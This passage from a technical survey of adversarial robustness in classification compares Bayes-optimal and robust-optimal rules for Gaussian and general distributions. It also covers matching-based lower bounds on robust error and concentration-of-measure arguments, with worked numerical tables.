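A more serious limitation is that a feature can be useful without being necessary. Suppose p = 1 in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, so that x₁ always equals the label. The weak features are still useful by the definition, and a network could still learn from them in the mislabelling experiment. But the rule that uses only x₁ now makes no mistakes and withstands every change smaller than 1. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training finds a fragile one. Their experiments show that networks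 rely on real but fragile patterns in the data, but not that the most accurate classifier must rely on them.

### Telling useful features from errors of learning

An attack on a trained network can reverse real evidence about the class, or it can exploit a mistake in what the network learned. Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish these cases for linear rules. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves the true score, and therefore the true probability of each class, unchanged. A consistent attack can't fool the Bayes-optimal rule, because that rule depends only on the true score.

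In the 10,000-coordinate example, the true score is the sum of the coordinates. Suppose a learner doesn't know this and estimates each weight by averaging the label times that coordinate over N training examples. The formulas of Vilucchio and colleagues then give these approximate ℓ∞ distances for a typical input.

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Any attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
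| 25 | 0.0004% | 0.056σ | 0.063σ |
| 100 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.086σ | 0.125σ |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻²² | 0.1σ | 1.25σ |
| Unlimited | below 10⁻²³ | 0.1σ | Impossible |

With 25 examples, the learned rule is almost never wrong on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can fool it at 0.063σ without touching the real evidence. More data remove this weakness. They do nothing about the attack at 0.1σ, which works by cancelling the evidence itself. (Keeping the true score exactly fixed is a strict condition. An attacker who may weaken the evidence without reversing it needs a smaller change than the last column gives.)

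Nobody knows the true score for photographs, so Crawford and colleagues substitute the combined output of four more networks, which differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation hardly changes this combined output, they call the perturbation an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks with perturbations of size 3/255 were bugs by their loosest threshold, but only 0.2% were at size 8/255.

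Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to affect the other networks, and accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, close to guessing. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original classification of about 86% of these images, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks. Agreement among networks is still imperfect evidence, because networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake.

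Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature and so produce a large false signal. In small models that compress 100 features into 20 units, vulnerability rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. Adversarially trained image networks also showed indirect signs of less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis cannot vary superposition directly in these networks, so they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

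The superposition account also explains the mislabelling result differently: the perturbations teach a new network something because they contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) brings the two accounts closer, arguing that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they are easy to flip and interfere heavily with others. This interference arises because the network has too few dimensions for its features. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no such shortage, so if superposition fully explained why networks are fragile, their fragility would not be evidence that the optimal classifier is fragile.

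## Overlapping Gaussian classes, where the trade-off can be computed exactly

The theorem about weak features limits how robust an accurate rule can be, but it doesn't identify the best rule under attack. Dobriban and colleagues found this robust-optimal classifier for two spherical Gaussian classes, so the accuracy given up for robustness can be computed exactly in that case.

One cannot find this classifier by choosing the best answer at each input separately, because the answer at one input also affects the robust error at every input from which an attacker can reach it. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, three Gaussian classes lie on a line, with 30% of the population in the middle class and 35% in each outer class. The Bayes-optimal rule chooses the middle class at its centre, where that class is the most probable. Yet a rule that never chooses the middle class has a lower robust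 error, because it gives the outer classes larger regions.

### Moving the means towards each other

Let the two classes have means −μ and μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. Write m for the ℓ2 length of μ, π for the share of the class at μ, and t for an input's position along the line through the means, with t = 0 halfway between them. The Bayes-optimal rule chooses the class at μ when t is above

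(σ² / 2m) · log((1 − π)/π).

Theorem 4.1 of Dobriban and colleagues covers attackers with an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than m. The robust-optimal rule is again a threshold on t, now at

(σ² / 2(m − ε)) · log((1 − π)/π).

This is the Bayes-optimal threshold for two classes whose means have each moved a distance ε towards the other. The lowest possible robust error is the Bayes error of those moved classes.

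For threshold rules this is easy to see, because the attacker's best move is to push each input by ε towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving the means. The hard part is to show that no curved or fragmented boundary does better. For any rule, an attack enlarges the region where the rule errs on a given class by ε on all sides. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions with the same initial probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) gains the least probability from this enlargement. The proof therefore replaces each of the rule's two error regions with a half-space of equal probability whose plane is perpendicular to the line through the means.

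The two half-spaces must also fit together into one classifier, without a gap between them. To show this, the proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Among all regions with a given probability under one class, the half-space on the far side has the highest probability under the other. The two half-spaces therefore cover the whole space, and any threshold where they overlap gives a rule at least as good as the original. The remaining step is to find the best position for the threshold on a line.

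A shorter argument gives the same optimum. Suppose the attacker ignores the classifier and shifts every input by ε towards the other class's mean. Any classifier's robust error is then at least the Bayes error of the shifted classes, and the threshold above attains that value. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) uses an argument of this kind for balanced classes. The longer proof also shows that for any classifier, some threshold rule has ordinary and robust errors that are both no higher. Varying the threshold therefore traces out the best combinations of the two errors that any classifier can achieve, including neural networks.

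### Balanced classes: as robust as possible, but not always robust

If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and both thresholds lie at the midpoint. The Bayes-optimal classifier is then also robust-optimal at every budget below m, so there is no trade-off. Its robust error still rises with the budget. With m = σ, the ordinary error is 15.9% and the robust error at ε = σ/2 is 30.9%, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve at that budget.

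A classifier that is as robust as possible can therefore still have a high robust error. Dan and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of balanced Gaussian classes that have the same Bayes error. In an example with 10,000 dimensions, σ = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the first pair has means at +0.06 and −0.06 in every coordinate. The second has means at +6 and −6 in one coordinate and equal means in all the others. The Bayes error is about one in a billion, and the Bayes-optimal rule is also robust-optimal for both pairs. Its robust error is 50% for the first pair, no better than guessing, but only about 1.4 in a billion for the second.

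### Unbalanced classes

When the classes have unequal shares, the threshold that minimises ordinary error differs from the one that minimises error under attack, so no rule minimises both. At the Bayes-optimal boundary, the two classes have equal weighted densities, meaning each class's density multiplied by its share. But the effect of a small boundary shift on error under attack depends on the weighted densities at a distance ε on either side of the boundary, and these need not be equal.

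Dobriban and colleagues work through the case m = σ = 1, with a minority share of 20% and a perturbation budget of 0.5. The Bayes-optimal threshold is 0.69. The majority's weighted density at 0.19, the edge of its vulnerable strip, is about twice the minority's at 1.19. Moving the threshold towards the minority therefore protects, at first, about two majority inputs for each minority input it exposes, and each further move lowers the robust error until the threshold reaches 1.39.

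| Threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error | Minority misclassified, no attack | Minority misclassified, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bayes-optimal) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% | 58% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50% | 69% |
| 1.39 (robust-optimal) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% | 81% |
| None (always "majority") | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Under attack, the rule that is most accurate on unperturbed inputs makes more errors than a constant rule, which ignores its input, and this is already true at budgets above about 0.46. The robust-optimal rule does better than both, but its robust error is only 1.4 percentage points lower than the constant rule's. A threshold of 1.00 removes 1.6 of the 2.2 points of avoidable robust error and lowers ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points.

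The robust-optimal rule leaves the minority class less robust than the Bayes-optimal rule does. Robust error is an average over the population, so the robust-optimal rule lowers it by giving up minority inputs that could be defended only by allowing more errors on the majority class. Attacks succeed on 81% of the minority class under this rule, compared with 58% under the Bayes-optimal one. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proves the same effect in a related Gaussian model. Whether the rule in the third row is an improvement depends on which mistakes matter, and it probably isn't one if the minority class is a disease.

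Unequal class shares normally make classification easier, because guessing the common class is right more often. However, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that they can increase the ordinary error of the robust-optimal rule. In one dimension, this happens once the budget exceeds half of m. The next table keeps m = σ = 1 and raises the budget to 0.75.

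| Minority share | Ordinary error, Bayes-optimal rule | Ordinary error, robust-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 22.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

As the minority class shrinks, the robust-optimal rule's ordinary error first rises, because the rule misclassifies a growing fraction of a class that is still large. Once it misclassifies nearly the whole class, its ordinary error falls with the minority's share.

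### Unequal directions and ℓ∞ attacks

Balanced classes avoid the trade-off above because both are spherical and the attacker can perturb inputs equally far in every direction. If either condition fails, the robust-optimal boundary may have to tilt.

When the classes share a covariance matrix Σ that is not a multiple of the identity, the Bayes-optimal rule weights the coordinates by Σ⁻¹μ. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* shows that the optimal robust rule against an ℓ2 attacker instead uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, as if every direction had extra noise of variance τ. Here τ times the length of this weight vector equals the attacker's budget. Directions whose within-class variance is much smaller than τ lose most of their weight.

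The flat classes from the section on equal spread had means 6 apart horizontally but only 0.2 apart vertically, and the Bayes-optimal rule failed on practically every input at a budget of 0.2. For the same budget, the formula gives τ ≈ 0.06 and a rule with an ordinary error of 0.11% and a robust error of 0.24%. Ignoring the vertical coordinate is only slightly worse, with errors of 0.13% and 0.26%. The formula's rule is almost completely robust, and it misclassifies only about one more input in 900 than the Bayes-optimal rule does without perturbations.

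For round classes and an ℓ∞ attacker, the robust-optimal weights are the coordinates of μ, each moved towards zero by ε, with any coordinate smaller than ε set to zero. Dobriban and colleagues proved that this is the best linear rule. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that it is the best rule of any kind, for any class shares, by the argument in which the attacker shifts the means. One of their examples has μ = (1.5, 2, 4) and a variance of 3. With balanced classes, it leads to these errors:

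| ℓ∞ budget | Robust-optimal weights | Its ordinary error | Its robust error | Robust error of the Bayes-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 2, 4) | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 1 | (0.5, 1, 3) | 0.39% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1.0% | 12.4% | 18.7% |

For balanced round classes, the Bayes-optimal and robust-optimal rules coincide only if all the nonzero coordinates of μ have the same size and that size is at least ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry implausible in practice, so there is usually some trade-off. They also show that the trade-off is mild for small ε, with the loss of ordinary accuracy growing only as ε². The loss grows this slowly because the Bayes-optimal rule minimizes ordinary error, and near a minimum a small change in the weights has almost no effect on the error.

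They take this as a sign that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in principle, although practical training methods rarely find them. That conclusion needs some care in high dimensions. For round classes with σ = 1, the factor that multiplies ε² in their bound contains n − (‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖₂)², where n is the number of coordinates with a nonzero mean. For example, with one strong coordinate of mean 1 and 10,000 weak ones of mean 0.02, that expression is about 1,900, and the bound applies only to budgets up to about 0.012.

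### Three classes, and a rule that jumps

With two Gaussian classes, the robust-optimal threshold moves smoothly as the budget grows, but a third class between them can make it jump. When the means are −2, 0 and 2, σ = 1, and the classes have the same shares as in the opening example (35%, 30% and 35%), the Bayes-optimal rule assigns a strip around zero to the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues derive the most robust rule among those that give the middle class at most one strip and put one outer class on each side.

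| Budget | Strip for the middle class | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 to 0.92 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 0.35 | −0.88 to 0.88 | 20.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.36 | None | 31.6% | 33.5% |

As the budget ε increases from 0.35 to 0.36, the strip disappears and the ordinary error rises by 11 percentage points, while the robust error barely changes. The strip disappears abruptly because, once it is narrower than 2ε, the attacker can push every middle-class input out of it. It then protects nothing and only makes the outer classes easier to attack, so the best strip is either wider than 2ε or absent. A similar choice arises for the small patches in the worst cases of Zhang and colleagues.

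The most robust rule of this form may never predict the most common class. At a budget of 0.5, it predicts the middle class only once that class's share reaches about 38%, when each outer class has 31%.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that their rule is the best among all rules that either never choose the middle class or keep the regions of the outer classes more than 2ε apart. They conjecture that no other rule beats it, and they prove this when the middle class is sufficiently rare. With the means above and a budget of 0.5, that proof applies to middle shares of up to 14%. The Bayes-optimal rule keeps the middle class at any share above 6.3%, so for shares between 6.3% and 14%, dropping the class is optimal under attack but not without one.

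In this example the rule jumps, but the lowest possible robust error changes continuously. Without Gaussian tails, that error can jump too. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three classes that an attacker can barely move to a single point, where any rule is right at most a third of the time, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If one class is even slightly further away, the attacker can't move it there, and the lowest robust error drops to 1/3.

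For three Gaussian means that do not lie on a line, even the symmetric case is unsolved. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that for equally common classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the Bayes-optimal rule is again robust-optimal. Neither of the two proofs for two classes carries over. The isoperimetric argument does not apply directly because the regions are wedges instead of half-spaces. The other proof shifts the means, but the shift needed to match the rule's robust error is larger than the attacker's budget.

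## How far robust and accurate decisions differ for general distributions

Few distributions have an exact solution like the one for two round Gaussian classes. But for any two equally common classes, one can compute the lowest achievable robust error without first finding a rule that achieves it.

### Robust error as a matching problem

The section on unequal spread used a theorem of this kind from Pydi and Jog, which pairs inputs of opposite classes that lie at most 2ε apart. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already proved a similar result. To write it as a formula, pair off the members of the two classes in any way that uses up both distributions, and let D be the lowest achievable probability that the members of a pair are more than 2ε apart. Then

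lowest robust error = ½ · (1 − D).

With a budget of zero, D is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

Let class A consist of inputs at 0, 1 and 5, and class B of inputs at 1.5, 6 and 9, with all six equally likely. With a perturbation budget of 0.6, two inputs from opposite classes conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart. The only such pairs are 1 and 1.5, and 5 and 6. For any rule, a perturbation within the budget can cause an error on at least one input from each pair, so the robust error is at least 2/6, even though the Bayes error is zero. The rules in the table assign class A up to the first switch point and change class at each switch point.

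| Switch points | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 3.25, 5.5 | 0 | 4/6 |
| 1.25, 3.25, 5.3 | 0 | 3/6 |
| 0.75, 3.25, 5.3 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The top row shows the nearest-data rule. Moving its last switch point to 5.3 protects the input at 6 without reducing ordinary accuracy. The inputs 1 and 1.5 are so close together that any boundary between them leaves both vulnerable to perturbation, so a rule must misclassify one to protect the other. Any rule with zero ordinary error therefore has a robust error of at least 3/6.

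A rule that reaches the bound can always be built by choosing a set S of class-B inputs to protect. The rule answers B at every point within ε of S and A everywhere else, so no attack within the budget can change its answer for an input in S. A class-A input more than 2ε from S is also safe, because an attack leaves it more than ε from S. The rule can therefore fail only on class-B inputs outside S and class-A inputs within 2ε of S. Pydi and Jog use a theorem of Volker Strassen to show that the best choice of S lowers this failure rate to the matching bound. In the example, S can be all of class B, and the rule then fails only at 1 and 5.

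As the budget ε grows, the lowest robust error in this example rises in steps, to 1/6 at ε = 0.25, 2/6 at 0.5 and 3/6 at 2.5. At budgets of 2.5 or more, no rule beats guessing, because one can pair every input of class A with an input of class B at most 2ε away.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that such bounds hold even for classifiers with zero ordinary error, whereas much earlier theory derived vulnerability from ordinary mistakes. Dohmatob's version counts a pair only if its members are at most ε apart, instead of 2ε, so the bound is weaker, though still valid. In the example, it is 1/6.

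### Bounds for image datasets

For a finite set of images, a standard matching algorithm can compute the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared the ℓ2 bounds with the losses of adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks had higher losses than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the two CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated, since an attacker needs a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to guessing on them than on the other datasets' classes.

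The true gap is at least as wide as the measured one, because a stronger attack could only raise the networks' losses. In ℓ∞, the classes were so well separated that Bhagoji and colleagues found the bounds less interesting. Pydi and Jog matched classes 3 and 5 in the same datasets and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Some of their bounds were non-zero, which rules out perfect robustness at those budgets even on the training images.

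However, such bounds give little information about the full distribution. On average, the lowest robust error on a sample is at most the lowest robust error on the distribution, because a rule can adapt to the sample. In the example with 10,000 weak features, matching a sample gives a bound of zero at a budget where the true value is 50%. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate typically grows exponentially with the dimension. A positive bound is therefore informative about the distribution, but a bound of zero doesn't show that a robust classifier exists.

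### More than two classes

With three or more classes, comparing pairs of inputs is not enough, because an attacker may be able to move inputs from several classes to the same point. For a rule that may answer at random, let g(x) be the probability that it classifies x correctly when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation before the random draw. If inputs of different classes can all be moved to one point, their values of g sum to at most 1, because the rule's probabilities of answering with each class at that point sum to 1. The highest robust accuracy is the largest average g can have under all these constraints.

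Suppose three equally common classes each occupy one corner of an equilateral triangle with side 1. With a budget of 0.55, an attacker can move inputs from any two corners to the same point, but not from all three. A deterministic rule can protect only one corner, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A rule that chooses at random between two classes wherever their inputs can meet has a robust error of 1/2. Above a budget of about 0.577, the attacker can move inputs from all three corners to the centre, and randomness no longer helps.

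*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this approach from counting errors to the losses used in training, most commonly cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The constraints stay the same, but the quantity to minimise is now the average of −log g. In the six-input example, the best rule gives each member of a conflicting pair a probability of ½, and the lowest possible loss is (4/6) · log 2, or about 0.46. The error bound alone would only show that the loss is at least 0.33. Considering only small groups of classes reduces the computation and still gives a valid lower bound, though perhaps a looser one.

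### Existence and uniqueness of the most robust rule

The existence of a rule that attains the lowest possible robust error requires proof. Defining robust error also takes care, because the set of inputs from which an attacker can succeed may be too irregular to have a well-defined probability in the usual sense. This problem disappears if the attacker must move by strictly less than ε, because the set of points within reach of any region is then open. Bungert and colleagues proved that a robust-optimal rule exists for this attacker. Morris and colleagues report that Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved existence for an attacker who may also move by exactly ε. For balanced classes, the matching theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues also shows that such a rule exists.

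Uniqueness fails more easily for robust-optimal rules. In the six-input example, one such rule gives up the input at 1 and another gives up the one at 1.5. García Trillos and García Trillos also point out that robust error doesn't depend on a rule's answers at points farther than ε from all data.

Robust-optimal rules can also differ in regions that contain data. Morris and colleagues use the fact that a robust-optimal rule stays robust-optimal if we delete, from the region where it answers 1, every part too thin to hold a ball of radius ε. Like the narrow middle strip in the previous section, such a part doesn't protect any of its points against perturbation. Deleting it can still change the ordinary error, so two robust-optimal rules may differ in accuracy. Frank's stricter notion of equivalence, from the section on gaps between classes, lets us ask when such differences matter, and Frank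 has found conditions for uniqueness in specific settings.

### What excess robust error consists of

Matching gives the lowest robust error but doesn't explain what determines its size. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues relate the robust error of any rule to two simpler quantities. One is its excess ordinary error, the amount by which its ordinary error exceeds the Bayes error. The other is B, the probability of a prediction change, which measures how much of the data lies near the decision boundary. If excess robust error is also measured from the Bayes error, then for every rule and every distribution

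½ · (excess ordinary error + B) ≤ excess robust error ≤ excess ordinary error + B.

We can prove the theorem by bounding the excess at each input x. Let Δ be the distance of the posterior probability η(x) from ½, so that the Bayes-optimal rule errs at x with probability ½ − Δ. If no permitted change to x alters the answer of the rule being evaluated, the attacker gains nothing, and the excess at x is 0 if that answer is the more probable label and 2Δ otherwise. If some permitted change does alter the answer, the attacker can cause a mistake whatever the label is, so the error probability is 1 and the excess is ½ + Δ, which lies between ½ and 1. In both cases the excess at x is between half and all of what x contributes to the sum, and averaging over x gives the theorem.

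The Bayes-optimal rule has zero excess ordinary error, so its excess robust error lies between B/2 and B, the range given in the first section. It is B when the labels near the boundary are certain, and B/2 when both labels are equally likely there. Another rule can have a lower excess robust error only if its B is smaller, and it will then have some excess ordinary error unless more than one rule is Bayes-optimal. A rule that minimises the sum of excess ordinary error and B has at most twice the lowest possible excess robust error.

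### How smoothness and margin set the unavoidable cost

How much of this loss is unavoidable depends on how η behaves near ½, which Zhang and colleagues describe with two numbers. The smoothness β limits how quickly η can change. For β up to 1, moving a distance h changes η by at most a constant times h^β, and larger values of β also restrict its derivatives. The margin exponent α limits how often η is close to ½. The probability that η(X) lies within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α. If η crosses ½ at a steady slope, α is 1. The input density again lies between two positive constants.

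The worst cases for β = 1, described in the section on unequal spread, are small patches where keeping both answers adds about ε to the robust error. For any β, η differs from ½ by about h^β in a patch of width h, so giving the whole patch one answer adds about h · h^β. The two increases are equal when h is about ε^(1/(β+1)).

The margin condition limits how many such patches there can be. Together they contain a share of about h times their number, and this share must not exceed (h^β)^α, so there are at most about h^(αβ−1) of them. Multiplying that number by ε gives the total unavoidable cost when αβ is below 1:

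ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

When αβ is above 1, near-ties are so rare that an ordinary boundary accounts for most of the increase in error, which is of order ε. At αβ = 1, the increase is also of order ε, with an extra logarithmic factor if β is above 1. The table gives some values.

| Smoothness β | Margin exponent α | Order of the unavoidable cost | Reduction from halving the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | ε^0.5 | 29% |
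| 0.5 | 1 | ε^0.67 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.5 | ε^0.75 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | ε | 50% |

These are worst cases over the family of distributions, and the gap is much smaller for some distributions. For the worst ones, neither more data nor a better learning method can remove the gap. If η is rougher in some directions than in others, the roughest direction alone determines the exponent.

A learner with n training examples also incurs error because it has to estimate η. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and a million examples in one dimension, this estimation error is smaller than the error due to the attack once the budget exceeds about 0.0001. In ten dimensions, where estimation is much harder, the budget has to reach about 0.1. Both figures ignore constant factors. Above this threshold, no learner can achieve both the best possible rate for ordinary error and the best possible rate for robust error across the family.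 The conflict can be mild. In one dimension, with a million examples and a budget of 0.001, learning at the best ordinary rate raises the excess robust error by a factor of about 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues tried a method that chooses the amount of smoothing by testing under attack. In a simulation with 400 examples, this gave a much lower B at large budgets than choosing by ordinary accuracy, and ordinary error rose only modestly. On a dataset of 569 breast tumours described by three measurements, the method's test error, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained networks.

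### How far the optimal boundary moves

For a fixed distribution and a shrinking budget, Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the robust-optimal and Bayes-optimal boundaries. They assume that data occur everywhere, that the densities are continuous and change at a limited rate near the Bayes-optimal boundary, and that the difference between the weighted densities of the two classes grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Within any bounded region, the two rules then disagree only close to the Bayes-optimal boundary:

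- within a distance of order ε, if that boundary is smooth, meaning that its direction changes at a limited rate;
- within a distance of order √ε, if it is only Lipschitz, which allows corners.

The smooth case follows from a balance at the robust-optimal boundary. Where the boundary is flat, the weighted density of class 1 at a distance ε inside its region must equal that of class 0 at a distance ε outside. If the densities change at a limited rate, the two weighted densities at the boundary itself can then differ by at most order ε. Since the difference grows in proportion to the distance from the Bayes-optimal boundary, that distance is also of order ε. Curvature adds only another term of order ε. (This argument assumes that the robust-optimal boundary is smooth, which nobody has proved in general. The full proof avoids the assumption by showing that one could lower the robust error by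 cutting a ball out of any region that reached too far.)

The decision boundary can move farther at corners. Suppose the Bayes-optimal region for class 1 is a wedge in the plane, and a rule rounds off its tip over a length r. The shorter boundary lowers B by about εr. The rule now misclassifies an area of about r², where the densities differ by about r, so the ordinary error rises by about r³. The best trade-off has r of order √ε. Ignoring constants, a budget of 0.0001 gives an r of about 0.01, a hundred times the budget. Morris and colleagues present this calculation as a heuristic sign that the √ε bound is optimal.

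An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, it guarantees only a distance of order 0.68 at a budget of 0.01. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, but the constant in the smooth case can grow in proportion to d. At a budget of 0.1 in ten dimensions, a version for finite samples needs about 10¹⁵ examples for a Lipschitz boundary and 10²⁰ for a smooth one, again ignoring constants.

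### Why fixed budgets can still force a large trade-off

Moving the boundary slightly reduces accuracy only a little if the densities change slowly there. In a strip of width ε beside the Bayes-optimal boundary, the weighted densities differ by order ε, so choosing the less probable class throughout the strip adds only order ε² to the ordinary error. But this holds as ε tends to zero for a fixed distribution, and the constants depend on that distribution.

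For the previous section's unbalanced Gaussian classes, with a minority share of 20%, the trade-off grows quickly with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.1, the Bayes-optimal rule's robust error is 1.6 percentage points above the Bayes error. Switching to the robust-optimal rule would lower robust error by only 0.04 points and ordinary accuracy by about as much. At the previous section's budget of 0.5, five times as large, both reductions are more than fifty times as large.

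The boundary can also stay within order ε while accuracy falls sharply. For the Gaussians with equal means and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, a budget of 0.1 moved the boundary by no more than 0.1 but quadrupled the ordinary error, because 0.1 is ten standard deviations of the narrow class. The theorem of Morris and colleagues covers this distribution, but the budget is so much larger than the narrow class's standard deviation that the densities vary greatly over the strip.

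At larger budgets, the robust-optimal rule may no longer resemble the Bayes-optimal one. In Pydi and Jog's example of two balanced Gaussian classes with the same variance, the robust-optimal rule changes from a threshold to a constant answer once the budget exceeds half the distance between the means. For the striped data from the first section, with stripes 0.05 wide, the Bayes-optimal rule has a robust error of 3.8% at a budget of 0.001, and matching inputs across each boundary shows that no rule does better. At the budget of 0.05 used in that section, a constant answer does better than the Bayes-optimal rule. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved also involves a large budget, enough for the attacker to move every weak feature's mean to that of the other class.

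## High dimension and the claims that adversarial examples are inevitable

The lower bounds in the previous section need a separate calculation for each distribution. In 2018, several papers proposed a more general obstacle to robustness based on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly all the mass lies close to any set of moderate probability. If a classifier's errors make up such a set, almost every input has an error nearby. But a Bayes-optimal classifier may make no errors, so whether the argument applies to it depends on each version's assumptions.

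### Concentration of measure

A random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. When n is large, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, whichever direction we call north, and a short step can take most points in the northern hemisphere into the southern one. The table gives the share of the surface that lies in the southern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it.

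| Dimensions | Share of the surface |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 500 | 98.7% |
| 3,072 | All but about 2 in 100 million |

Paul Lévy found that, among all sets that cover at least half of the sphere, a hemisphere covers the least area after each set is enlarged by the same distance. The shares in the table are therefore minimums for any such set, however scattered or irregular.

For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the isoperimetric inequality from the section on equal spread plays the same role. Enlarging a set of probability Φ(a) by a distance η gives it a probability of at least Φ(a + η). A typical input has length √n, so a fixed distance η becomes smaller relative to the input's length as n grows.

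### How a small error spreads

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) turned this into an argument about classifiers for any distribution with the property. Let α(b) be the largest share of the data that can lie more than b away from a set of probability at least ½. Suppose a classifier errs on a set E whose probability e is larger than α(b₁).

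Then more than half of the data lie within b₁ of E. Otherwise, the data farther than b₁ from E would have probability at least ½, so all but a share α(b₁) of the data would lie within b₁ of them. Since E has probability greater than α(b₁), some point of E would also lie within b₁ of them, which contradicts their being farther than b₁ from E. Enlarging the error set by another b₂, after the first b₁, then covers all but a share α(b₂) of the data.

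In many families of distributions, α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n), with constants k₁ and k₂ and distances scaled so that inputs stay about equally far apart as n grows. All but a share γ of the data then lie within

(√ln(k₁/e) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n)

of an error. (The published theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, but its proof needs the sum of two roots.) For the sphere in 500 dimensions, an error of 1% puts 99% of inputs within about 0.26 of a mistake, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

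Gaussians, uniform distributions on cubes and balls, and random permutations all have this property. So does any distribution with independent coordinates, if distance is the number of coordinates that the attacker changes. With 10,000 independent coordinates, an attacker who changes up to 304 of them can make any classifier with 1% error misclassify 99% of inputs. Images are a less obvious case because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Without concentration the argument fails, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes that a classifier can then make mistakes without having any adversarial examples.

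### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the perfect rule is obvious. Inputs lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier must identify which. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving each input along its own sphere, so that its true label never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

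By their theorem, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n, where e is the classifier's error rate on that sphere and n is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, this gives the following limits.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Highest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
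| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 |

To increase the distance between the data and its errors from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier has to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. Networks of three different designs came close to the maximum distance for their error rates, which suggests that their errors could not be much farther from the data unless the error rates were lower.

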